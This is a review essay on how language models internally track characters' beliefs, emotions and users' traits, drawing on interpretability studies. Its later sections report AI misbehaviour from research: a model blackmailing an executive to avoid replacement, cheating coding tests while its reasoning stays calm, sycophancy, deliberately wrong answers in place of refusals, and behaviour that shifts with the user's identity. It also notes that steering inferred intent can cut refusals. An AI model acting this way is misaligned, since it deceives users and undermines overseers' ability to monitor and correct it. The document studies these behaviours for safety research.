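Psychologists have used the following false-belief task since the 1980s, mostly with young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologist asks where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know Anne moved it. A child who answers "the box" is reporting where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is.

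According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the leading language models match people on many tests of working out what someone believes, but simple changes to the test stories can make the models fail. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B on stories selected to be difficult. Both are older models, and adults sometimes fail on altered stories too, so these failures don't clearly distinguish models from people.

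A correct answer is also weak evidence of how the model reached it. Versions of the Sally-Anne story are common in training text, so a model may simply have learned that the answer is the basket. It could also use a shortcut, such as naming the first location whenever a character has been away.

There are three main accounts of what happens inside the model. It may have machinery specific to minds, which it uses for beliefs and little else. It may have general-purpose machinery for any record that can go out of date, and use it for Sally's belief too. Or it may have memorised how stories of this kind usually go. If a task has the same structure but no people in it, machinery specific to minds should play no part, but general-purpose machinery should still work. A memorised story pattern should stop helping once the task no longer looks like a story.

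Testing models on new stories is a first check on whether they have memorised the answers. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on 192 passages written for research rather than taken from the classic tests. They varied which location was mentioned first and which last, so a model could not do well by always choosing the first or the last. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average across all models was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters.

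So some models can handle new stories, although these fairly small ones did it poorly. Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than when it said he looked for the book. Writers may tend to use "thinks" when a character is mistaken, and a model could learn that pattern from text without representing what John saw.

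### Finding the belief inside the model

In an early study, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of belief inside Mistral-7B. They gave the model stories about characters such as Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. They followed each story with a statement, such as "The pitcher contains almond milk." They trained probes on the output of each attention head to tell whether the statement was true and, separately, whether Noor believed it.

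Probes on many of the attention heads could tell whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at identifying Noor's belief, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

Steering showed that some of this information could affect the answers. Mistral-7B answered 33% of the false-belief questions correctly without steering, and 66% when Zhu and colleagues pushed its activations towards "Noor believes this, but it is false". The same push lowered its accuracy from 95% to 85% on stories in which Noor had seen the swap. A random push left the false-belief score at 33%. A push along the direction for Noor's belief alone gave 30%, even though that direction best revealed what she believed.

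These results show that the model represents Noor's belief somewhere, but not how it works out what Noor believes. Explaining how requires tracing the information from the story to the answer.

### Bob, Carla and two drinks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced that path in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using very simple stories. In one, Bob and Carla are working in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other has done. If the question is what Bob believes a container holds, the answer is "beer" for the bottle and "unknown" for the cup.

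Many models, especially small ones, couldn't reliably work out what someone believes. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right about 95% of the time, and Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B also did well.

As Llama-3-70B processes the story, it gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, a pattern in the activations that records whether the item came first or second among items of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second. The ID depends on position, not the word, so if the story began with Carla, she would have the ID "first character".

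The model uses these IDs in a procedure that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. One copy of the ID, the address, is stored beside a piece of information, called the payload. Another copy, the pointer, is stored at the later token where the model needs that information. The model finds the payload by matching the pointer to the address, much as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat by matching the number on the owner's ticket to the number pinned to the coat. The researchers suggest that this is useful because a model processes the story before it reaches the question. It can leave every fact where it is, with an address, and fetch only the one that the question requires.

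Attention does the matching. Each head computes a query q from the later token's activation and a key k from each earlier token's activation, and gives the earlier token a weight

weight ∝ exp(q · k / √d)

where d is the number of entries in q and k. Suppose, as a toy example, that each matching ID adds 3 to the number in the brackets. A question about Bob and the bottle matches both IDs stored at "beer" and neither of those stored at "coffee", so the scores are 6 and 0. The weight on "beer" is then e⁶ / (e⁶ + 1), or 99.8%. A question about Bob and the cup matches one ID at each drink. The weights are equal and neither drink stands out, which at least fits the correct answer, "unknown".

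The model needs two lookbacks to answer the question about Bob's bottle. It uses the binding lookback to work out which drink the question is about. At the word "beer", the model stores copies of the IDs for Bob and the bottle as the address, along with beer's own ID, "first drink", as the payload. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer", where they serve as the pointer. Because the pointer matches the address, the model copies "first drink" to the colon.

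The answer lookback then turns that ID into a word. "First drink" now becomes the pointer, the matching ID at "beer" is the address, and the payload is the word "beer". In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, patching locates the steps as follows:

| Step | Token | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Character and object have their IDs | "Bob" and "bottle" | 20–34 |
| Address sits beside the payload "first drink" | "beer" | 33–38 |
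| Final token holds "first drink" | final colon | 34–52 |
| Attention fetches the word | final colon | 52–56 |
| Final token holds "beer" | final colon | after 56 |

### A wrong answer predicted in advance

The evidence for these steps comes from patching tests, each on 80 pairs of stories that the model answers correctly. In one pair, the original story is the one about Bob and Carla. The question is about Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee", the second drink. The other story puts Carla first and changes the drinks, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the final colon from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time.

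After layer 56, the copied activation should contain the word "tea", and the patched model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, the activation should contain only the pointer "first drink". The first drink in the original story is beer, so the patched model should answer "beer", and it consistently did, although "beer" is the wrong answer to both questions.

This is strong evidence for ordering IDs, because the colon simply holding the answer could not explain "beer". In another test, the researchers swapped the IDs at the characters and objects. The answer changed to the other drink when they held the activations at the drinks fixed, but not when they let those activations update, because the address and pointer then changed together and still matched.

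Several of the tests also worked when the researchers patched only a small part of the activation:

h_new = W h_other + (I − W) h_original

Here W is a table of numbers that keeps the part of an activation lying in a chosen subspace (a small set of directions), and I − W keeps the rest. For example, if h_original is (2, 1, 0), h_other is (5, 7, 3) and the subspace is only the third direction, the result is (2, 1, 3). If changing only the part in the subspace has the predicted effect, the information is probably in those few directions.

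### When one character can see the other

In other stories, Bob can observe Carla but Carla can't observe Bob, so Bob should know that the cup contains coffee. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model handles this with a visibility lookback. It creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy there as an address, and sends another to the question's tokens as a pointer.

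The researchers tested this by patching from a story in which the character can see into one in which the character can't. Patching the visibility sentence between layers 10 and 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch was enough alone, but both together worked. This fits a lookback at those layers, because changing only one copy of the ID would leave the pointer and address mismatched.

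The payload is less certain. The researchers think it is the observed character's ordering ID, which the model could use to find what that character did. Blocking attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences supports this idea but does not prove it.

The same pattern appeared in the two other models, and in Llama-3-70B on BigToM, the set of more natural stories that includes Noor the barista. However, the IDs were in different subspaces in BigToM than in the restaurant stories, so a detector built on one set of stories might miss the same computation in the other. When the stories had three characters, all three models could solve the version in which nobody sees anything, but none consistently solved the version in which some characters can see others.

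These lookbacks use ordering IDs and addresses, which would work just as well for tracking which parcel is in which van as for tracking beliefs. The task may have encouraged such a general method, because the prompt states that characters believe only what they did or saw, which makes the question similar to looking up an entry in a table. A model with additional machinery for reasoning about minds might not need it here.

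### One slot for the value, and a router for the viewpoint

In the restaurant stories, Bob can lack information but never holds a false belief. A model also has to handle direct conflicts between belief and reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested where a model separates the two.

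Researchers trained a search to find a small subspace of a model's activations that controls its answers about Anna's belief. Copying that subspace from a story in which Anna believes "green" should change the answer about her belief to green. They then copied the same subspace while asking the model about reality. If the subspace were a store for beliefs, this should have had little effect on the model's answers.

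The subspace affected answers about reality almost as much as answers about belief. The effect was 95% as large in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. Steele and colleagues call this subspace a value slot, which holds a colour whether that colour is what Anna believes or what is true.

The separation happens at the end of the question instead, in what the researchers call a router. To find it, they took part of an activation from an unrelated sentence about someone's belief, with a different object and colour, and inserted it at the end of a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. In every case, the model then answered with the colour Anna believed the object to be, not the colour from the unrelated sentence. The inserted part had changed whose version of the facts the model reported without adding a new fact.

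The model uses separate routers for belief and reality, and using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the normal effect. The model also uses both routers when nobody is steering it. In ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed almost nothing.

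In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe could tell perfectly whether a colour word came from a clause about belief or one about reality, but the subspace that controls the value doesn't separate the two. Someone relying on probes alone could easily have reached the opposite conclusion about the slot.

The slot can hold a belief that the text states outright or one that the model has to derive, as when Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but missed a later coat of red. In the base models, a subspace trained on one kind of belief had 74–97% of its usual effect on the other. Changing what the character had seen changed the derived belief in about 99% of cases and left the stated belief almost untouched. Steele and colleagues think that a lookback like the one found in the restaurant stories derives the belief and writes it into the slot.

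In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same researchers found that models also use this combination of slot and router for paintings, memories and hypothetical situations. A model uses much the same computation to represent a flower that is red in reality but purple in a portrait as it does to represent a cup that Anna wrongly thinks is blue. This suggests that the mechanism isn't specific to tracking what people believe.

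### A sudden ability, or a missing cue?

Steele and colleagues also found that the ability to work out beliefs appears rather abruptly as models grow. In their test, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, but Carol sees only Anna painting. Three models with about 3 billion parameters could not reliably work out what colour Carol thinks the cup is, while three with about 7 billion succeeded. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on who had painted last, which suggests that it was often repeating the most recent colour.

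Prompting explains part of the jump. After four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B again reached 87%, this time regardless of the order, so it apparently had the ability but needed a cue to use it. But when belief and reality conflicted directly, examples taught the small model only another shortcut.

A similar gap appears on questions about beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B answered these correctly 9% of the time, and the version trained to follow instructions 94%, but prompting the base version to work through the two steps raised its accuracy to close to 100%. So a model that fails a simple theory-of-mind test may still have the ability to pass it, which matters to anyone who uses such tests to judge what a model can't do.

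### Out-of-date photographs and copied lists

Sahin and colleagues made the most direct comparison between reasoning about minds and reasoning about other things, giving Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct three kinds of task with the same structure. In the belief task, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. The owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the model is asked where Alice would go to find it. In the photograph task, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the model is asked where the truck is in the photograph.

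The code task uses a Python program instead of a story. The line `b = a.copy()` makes b a separate copy of the list a, while `b = a` makes b another name for the same list. If the program then changes an entry of a from R to S, b still contains R in the first case but contains S in the second. The copied list is then out of date in the same way as Alice's belief and the photograph.

The researchers patched each of the model's 1,920 attention heads in turn and measured the effect on the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities:

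score of a head = (logit of predicted answer − logit of original answer, with the head patched) − (the same difference without patching)

Some pairs of prompts changed whether the belief was out of date but kept the correct answer the same, and others did the reverse. This separated two groups of attention heads. Divergence heads, mainly in layers 29 to 35, respond to whether a record still agrees with the world, and retrieval heads, mainly in layers 36 to 46, fetch the answer. When both things changed at once, the sum of the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed effects, so the groups seem to contribute almost independently.

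The divergence heads were largely the same in the three tasks. The correlation between the heads' scores was 0.757 for beliefs and photographs, 0.902 for beliefs and code, and 0.848 for photographs and code. Most of the 1,920 heads had almost no effect on any task (only 49 had a statistically significant effect in the belief task), so these correlations mainly show that the few strong heads were the same. Surprisingly, though, the heads' scores for beliefs were more similar to their scores for Python lists than to their scores for photographs.

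Sahin and colleagues used steering to test whether the heads also carry the same signal. They took 22 divergence heads, chosen for their effect in the belief task, and computed a direction for each head from the difference between prompts with an out-of-date record and prompts without one. They did this separately for beliefs, photographs and code, then added the directions while the model answered questions about beliefs. Compared with random directions of the same length, the belief directions moved the answers by 20.9 logits, the photograph directions by 23.2 and the code directions by 15.6.

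These effects are large, since a change of 5 logits multiplies the odds between two answers by about 150. The photograph directions' small lead over the belief directions probably means little in itself. But the photograph directions did at least as well even though the belief directions had an advantage, because the researchers tested them on the same prompts they had used to compute them.

Transfer to questions about photographs and code was weaker. On photograph questions, the belief directions had 68% of the effect of the photograph directions, and the code directions had 23%. On code questions, the belief directions had 36% of the effect of the code directions, and the photograph directions had 39%. The tasks therefore seem to share a signal but also to have components of their own, and it isn't clear what those components do.

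The researchers also changed the divergence signal just before the main retrieval heads. These heads then attended more to the other location, which suggests that the signal guides their attention. But the model's answers were harder to change than its attention. At the chosen strength, 31% of answers about true beliefs and only 5% of answers about false beliefs switched to the other location.

This account is roughly compatible with the two earlier ones. A signal at the end of the question selects either the original or the current value, and a lookback could then fetch the word. The router that Steele and colleagues found also acts at the end of the question. Nobody has shown that the router and the divergence signal are the same, but all three groups studied versions of Qwen2.5-14B, so it would be a convenient model for testing this.

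### Theory of mind in a tiny share of the parameters

An earlier study had seemed to point towards something more specialised. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, reported that they could damage a model's theory of mind by changing about 0.001% of its parameters. They estimated how sensitive each parameter was from the average of its squared gradient on false-belief tasks:

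sensitivity of parameter i = average of (gᵢ)²

where gᵢ is how quickly the model's error changes when parameter i changes slightly. They selected the most sensitive parameters, left out those that were also important for ordinary text, and replaced the rest with an average value.

Scores on a set of theory-of-mind tasks fell from 61.7% to 49.0% in Llama-3-8B and from 66.9% to 43.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Changing random parameters had no such effect. Wu and colleagues tried many settings and reported the most damaging one for each model, so these drops are something of a worst case.

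The alterations damaged more than theory of mind, so the result doesn't establish that the models have a small module for reasoning about minds. The altered models were worse at copying text, especially long passages, and most did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.85 to 8.12 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers trace the damage to how these models represent each token's position. The sensitive parameters strongly affect this representation, and changing them also disturbs where attention goes. A model that loses track of where things are in a text will have trouble with the question about Sally's marble, but also with many other tasks. In Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use the same method of representing positions, the procedure did no damage, and the average score rose slightly.

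The individual scores make the label "theory of mind" seem to fit even less well. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score on one type of false-belief question rose from 87.5% to 96% after the damage. The average fell largely because the model did worse on control versions, such as those in which someone tells the character the truth. That pattern looks more like failing to take in all the relevant sentences than losing the concept of other minds.

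### What machinery for minds would look like

The best evidence that some parts of a model are specific to beliefs comes from an AI system that runs interpretability experiments. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system tested Pythia-1B, a small open model, on questions in which a character is wrong about a fact. In one example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. Switching off one attention head in the fourth layer cut correct answers about the character's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts and perplexity hardly changed. Switching off three other heads cut correct answers about the facts from 78% to 21% and raised correct answers about the belief to 100%.

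This clean separation may not be specific to beliefs, because the character's belief is in the prompt, while the model learned the fact in pretraining. A head that copies information from the prompt would be essential for reporting the belief and useless for recalling the fact. A simple check would be to replace James with a misprinted poster that gives the venue as Los Angeles. If the same head mattered just as much for the poster, its role would be to copy information from the prompt, whether or not that information is someone's belief.

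General-purpose machinery is the best-supported of the three accounts. The value slot works for reality as well as for belief, and the main divergence heads respond to lists in Python. Memorised stories can't explain these results or the wrong answer "beer". The memorisation account is possible only in a more abstract version, in which a model has learned a template for anything that someone records, then changes, then asks about. Sahin and colleagues accept that their regular stories don't rule this out. But a template that covers beliefs, photographs and program code is hard to tell apart from general-purpose machinery.

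The argument that models have no mechanism specific to reasoning about minds is weaker, because it relies on researchers not having found one. These experiments use short stories, mostly with one or two characters and two possible answers, and don't test how a model works out what people want or intend. Most of them also examine cases the model gets right, so they don't explain why it fails on more complicated stories.

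In humans, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to matched stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence of specialised machinery. The equivalent in a model would be a set of heads or neurons whose removal ruined answers about beliefs but left answers about photographs, maps and code intact. The tasks would have to be equally difficult for the model beforehand, since removing almost anything useful tends to hurt the harder task more. The effect would also have to carry over to new stories and new wording, and ideally to desires and intentions. Stories with three or more characters would help too, because the model would have to track who believes what instead of just choosing between an old value and a current one.

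For now, activity in these parts would be a poor sign of deception, because a chatbot needs the same parts to detect and correct a user's mistaken beliefs and, on present evidence, also uses many of them to debug programs. Removing them would harm honest uses as well as dishonest ones. Prakash and colleagues hope that knowing the internal signs of belief tracking will help people detect deceit and manipulation that the output doesn't reveal. But the experiments deal with characters in stories, whereas manipulation depends on what a model represents about its user, including how that person feels.

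## How chat models represent emotions and the user

Researchers have found patterns in chat models' activations that correlate with emotions and with a user's purpose or beliefs. Steering with some of these patterns changes how often a model blackmails, cheats or refuses requests. Not every such pattern amounts to theory of mind. A pattern that represents a user's age doesn't, because age isn't a mental state, and neither does one that responds to anything frightening, whoever is in danger, because it doesn't represent what a particular person feels.

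### Vectors for 171 emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reasoned that the Assistant might draw on representations of emotion that the model had formed in pretraining. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote one-paragraph stories about a character experiencing that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics.

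The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged each story's activations, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. An emotion's vector is the average for that emotion minus the average across all emotions.

Some of these vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers collected activations on emotionally neutral text and found the directions that accounted for half of their variation. They removed those directions from every emotion vector, much as ablation removes a direction from an activation. This made the readings less noisy but left the main findings unchanged. The method can't remove a confound that appears only in emotional stories, such as melodramatic wording.

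Vocabulary is the most obvious confound of that kind. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) identified emotions in texts by averaging static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. This worked even on new topics and in texts that never named the emotion. For example, a story can convey a man's desperation without the word "desperate" by mentioning his arrest, his lost job and his wife's departure. Identifying emotions in stories is therefore weak evidence that a model has concepts of emotion.

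In another test, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model messages that differed only in how much Tylenol, a painkiller, the user reported taking. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. This result is harder to explain by vocabulary.

Emotion vectors in other models have a similar general arrangement to Claude's. The main dimension along which Claude's vectors differ has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. The correlation with emotional intensity was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. The study didn't test whether the vectors affect behaviour. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language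 Models* (2026) reports that nine small models all responded to emotion steering in the expected direction, but its main figures measure the emotion's own activity rather than harmful conduct.

### From preferences to blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect what Claude chooses. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs, then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active as the model read about them (a correlation of 0.71), and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (−0.74).

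They then steered with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, on half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the average score of those activities by 212 points, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that the model prefers activity A to activity B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

If the model had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would therefore choose that activity about 77% of the time after a gain of 212, and 15% after a loss of 303. The researchers added the vectors at the words describing the activity, so steering may have changed how pleasant that activity seemed to the model rather than its general preferences.

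The blackmail test bears more directly on safety. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and reads that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) cite the finding that steering the model toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this rate to 72%, while steering it the opposite way lowered the rate to 0%. The released model rarely resorts to blackmail, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).

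Anger had a less regular effect. Moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Hewitt had warned that a longer vector need not produce more of the same behaviour, and this result is an example with a vector taken from the model's own activations. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, so unpleasant emotions do not always make a model more dangerous.

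Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating, a behaviour known as reward hacking. In one example, activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered a cheat, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it. Reducing "calm" also led to outbursts in capital letters in the model's reasoning. When steered towards "desperate", the model sometimes cheated just as much while its reasoning stayed composed, so the text gave no warning.

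The emotion vectors also affected sycophancy, where the pleasant emotions may be the risky ones. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training for warmth. When users stated false beliefs, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and the gap was 12.1 points when users also expressed emotion. That study used training rather than steering, but it suggests that developers shouldn't try to reduce a model's desperation simply by making it more affectionate.

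### Whose emotion the vectors represent

In most conversations the user's mood and a suitable reply have similar emotional content, so a reading could reflect either. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight messages for which the two should differ, including one from a user who has just put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Readings at the end of the user's message and just before the reply had a correlation of only 0.11, and the "loving" reading rose before the reply in all eight cases. The reading just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotion of the reply, compared with 0.59 for the reading from the user's message. Eight messages is a small sample, but the model evidently doesn't just copy the user's mood.

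*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains that the model also has separate representations for the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. These representations are tied to roles in the conversation rather than to particular people, so the model represents the user's emotion as the present speaker's while the user is speaking and as the other speaker's during the reply. This is the part of the study closest to theory of mind, because the model keeps one party's feelings apart from the other's.

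One of the 171 main vectors, "terrified," reflects how dangerous the user's situation is rather than how the user feels about it. In one version of the Tylenol message, the user feels great after taking 8,000 mg and asks for more. In the later layers, the vector is more active than it is for a safe dose, even while the model is still processing the user's cheerful words.

The vectors also do not store a lasting emotional state for any character, including Claude. They represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text or to what the model is about to write. When Claude writes a story, they represent the character's emotions and may return to representing Claude's own reactions at the end. Earlier context can still affect them. For example, two messages about an anniversary party said that the couple's marriage had been going either well or badly, then continued with the same sentence.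 The later layers still represented the difference during that sentence. The model can also use attention to retrieve emotional information from earlier tokens, much as it retrieves a character's belief in a story.

This complicates monitoring. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became active when the model read the executive's desperate emails, and again later when the model was considering blackmail. An alarm triggered by the vector's activity alone could have gone off at the emails, before the model had done anything wrong.

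Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply subjective experience. Goldenberg and Gross think even that term is too strong. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, whereas Claude's vectors, in their view, only influence the output as any other context would. The lack of a lasting state supports their view. Their claim that the model's attention doesn't narrow is weaker, because attention weights depend on activations, and Sahin and colleagues changed where a model's heads attended by steering it. The blackmail result shows that the vectors can change harmful behaviour, whether or not "emotion" is the right word for them.

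### When the user announces a harmful purpose

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a preliminary study of how a user's stated purpose affects the answers of an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The model was giving wrong answers instead of openly refusing.

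The model still had the information. A feature that marks correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. The failure came at the next step, where certain attention heads normally find the option with this feature and carry its letter forward. Once the user had stated a harmful purpose, a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect" became active where the model was choosing its answer. It interacted with features for harmful content in the options and reduced the attention the options received.

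A toy example shows how this could reverse an answer. Suppose being correct adds 3 to an option's attention score, and the other option scores 0. The correct option then gets e³ / (e³ + 1), or 95%, of the attention. If the harm features on the correct option subtract 4, its score drops to −1 and its share to 27%, although the feature for correctness hasn't changed.

Steering against "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93%. Making the wrong option look more harmful restored it to 81%, because attention then moved back to the correct option. Weakening the harm feature on the correct option didn't reliably help, so this explanation is incomplete. The pretrained version of the model scored 100% whatever purpose the user stated, which suggests that post-training either created this mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

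The study shows that a stated purpose can change how a model uses the information it represents. It doesn't show that the model infers purposes, because the text stated the purpose and the features involved respond to harmful phrases. The same "refuse and redirect" feature also interacts with a feature for lists of medical symptoms, where the model tends to refer people to a doctor. Describing symptoms doesn't suggest harmful intent, so the mechanism probably represents a reason to withhold an answer rather than the user's intentions.

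### What a model infers about its user

Most work on how models represent their users has dealt with simpler attributes. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented TalkTuner, a prototype that used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. A dashboard showed users what the model had apparently inferred about them.

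The probes' accuracy of 94–98% looks less impressive beside a result in *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026). A classifier trained on the words of the same conversations, not the model's activations, scored 92–98%. Another language model had played the users and written lines that revealed the users' attributes. The probes' scores therefore don't show whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users.

Attributes that users state outright cause a similar problem. Probes in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) identified users' demographic groups perfectly from their self-introductions. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on explicit cues and tested them on natural conversations, where users usually didn't state their attributes. The probes' scores fell from at least 0.98 to about 0.4, where 1 is perfect.

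Holmov and colleagues avoided stated attributes by asking three open models multiple-choice questions about the users in real conversations and jailbreak prompts. They took each model's answers as its beliefs about the user, right or wrong, and trained two tables of numbers, A and B:

v = A h

h′ = h + B v

One matrix compresses the model's activation at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers. A second matrix adds them to the activations of another copy of the model, which hasn't seen the conversation. Training adjusts both matrices until the second copy answers questions about the user as the first one did, so the 128 numbers have to contain what the first copy inferred. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering through these numbers changed the model's answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering. But it also changed answers about other attributes 37% of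 the time.

One of the 13 attributes was whether the user had good intentions. When the researchers steered Llama's inference from "adversarial" to "benign", it refused 62% of a set of harmful requests instead of 98%, although the requests were the same. Steering its inference about gender had no more effect than steering in a random direction. An attacker with access to the model's activations could steer the inferred intent to reduce refusals.

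The label "intent" may overstate what this direction represents. The direction was almost the same as those for a hostile tone, distrust of AI and low tolerance for errors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. It may therefore not distinguish a rude but harmless customer from a polite one who wants to poison someone, which a model would have to do to represent intent properly.

Subtler cues also affect a model's answers. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five open models pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about age, gender or race, such as slang or a mention of playground games. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. The researchers measured how much the hints changed the activation:

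size of signal = ‖h with hints − h without hints‖ / ‖h for the request alone‖

Recommendations tended to change more when the signal was larger, with correlations of up to 0.87. The pattern was clearest for hints that the user was Black or a child, which changed the recommendations of all five models. Removing the direction for a hint could suppress its effect, and often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. When a conversation contained two kinds of hint, their signals largely added together inside the model, but the change in recommendations was 28–38% smaller than the sum of the separate changes. Natural language autoencoders turn activations into written descriptions, which also mention users' traits.

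Frontier models can also recognise individuals. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 that it was working for various real and invented people. When the user was apparently Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious than with ordinary users. It was also less confident that it would do what it had said it would. Among the 24 models tested, recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI almost never mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. The researchers measured only behaviour. Their results suggest that safety tests with made-up users could miss some of a model's behaviour with real ones.

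A model can represent a user's age, race and identity, which aren't mental states, without a theory of mind. These representations matter for harmful conduct because a model could use them to choose whom to mislead or refuse.

### What the user believes

A small study, *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), comes closer to theory of mind. A simulated user implied a view on a common misconception, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, then talked about something else for three to six turns before returning to the subject. A probe on Qwen3-8B's activations was 81.7% accurate at identifying from the last message whether the user believed the claim, rejected it or was unsure. A classifier that used only the words was 57.9% accurate, so Garg's objection has less force here.

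The model seemed to look up the user's belief when the subject came up again. When the researcher blocked attention to the user's opening message, the probe's accuracy on the belief fell to 38–40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. A separate probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80%, so the model's representation of the user's belief was at least partly separate from its representation of the facts. But the belief direction differed greatly from one fact to another, and steering with it didn't reliably change the replies, so the model may not have used the information that the probe found.

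A sycophantic model does seem to use the user's belief. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a few early attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt, where it biases the answer. Switching those heads off greatly reduced sycophancy and mostly preserved accuracy. But a model could copy an opinion this way without representing it as something the user thinks or wants to hear.

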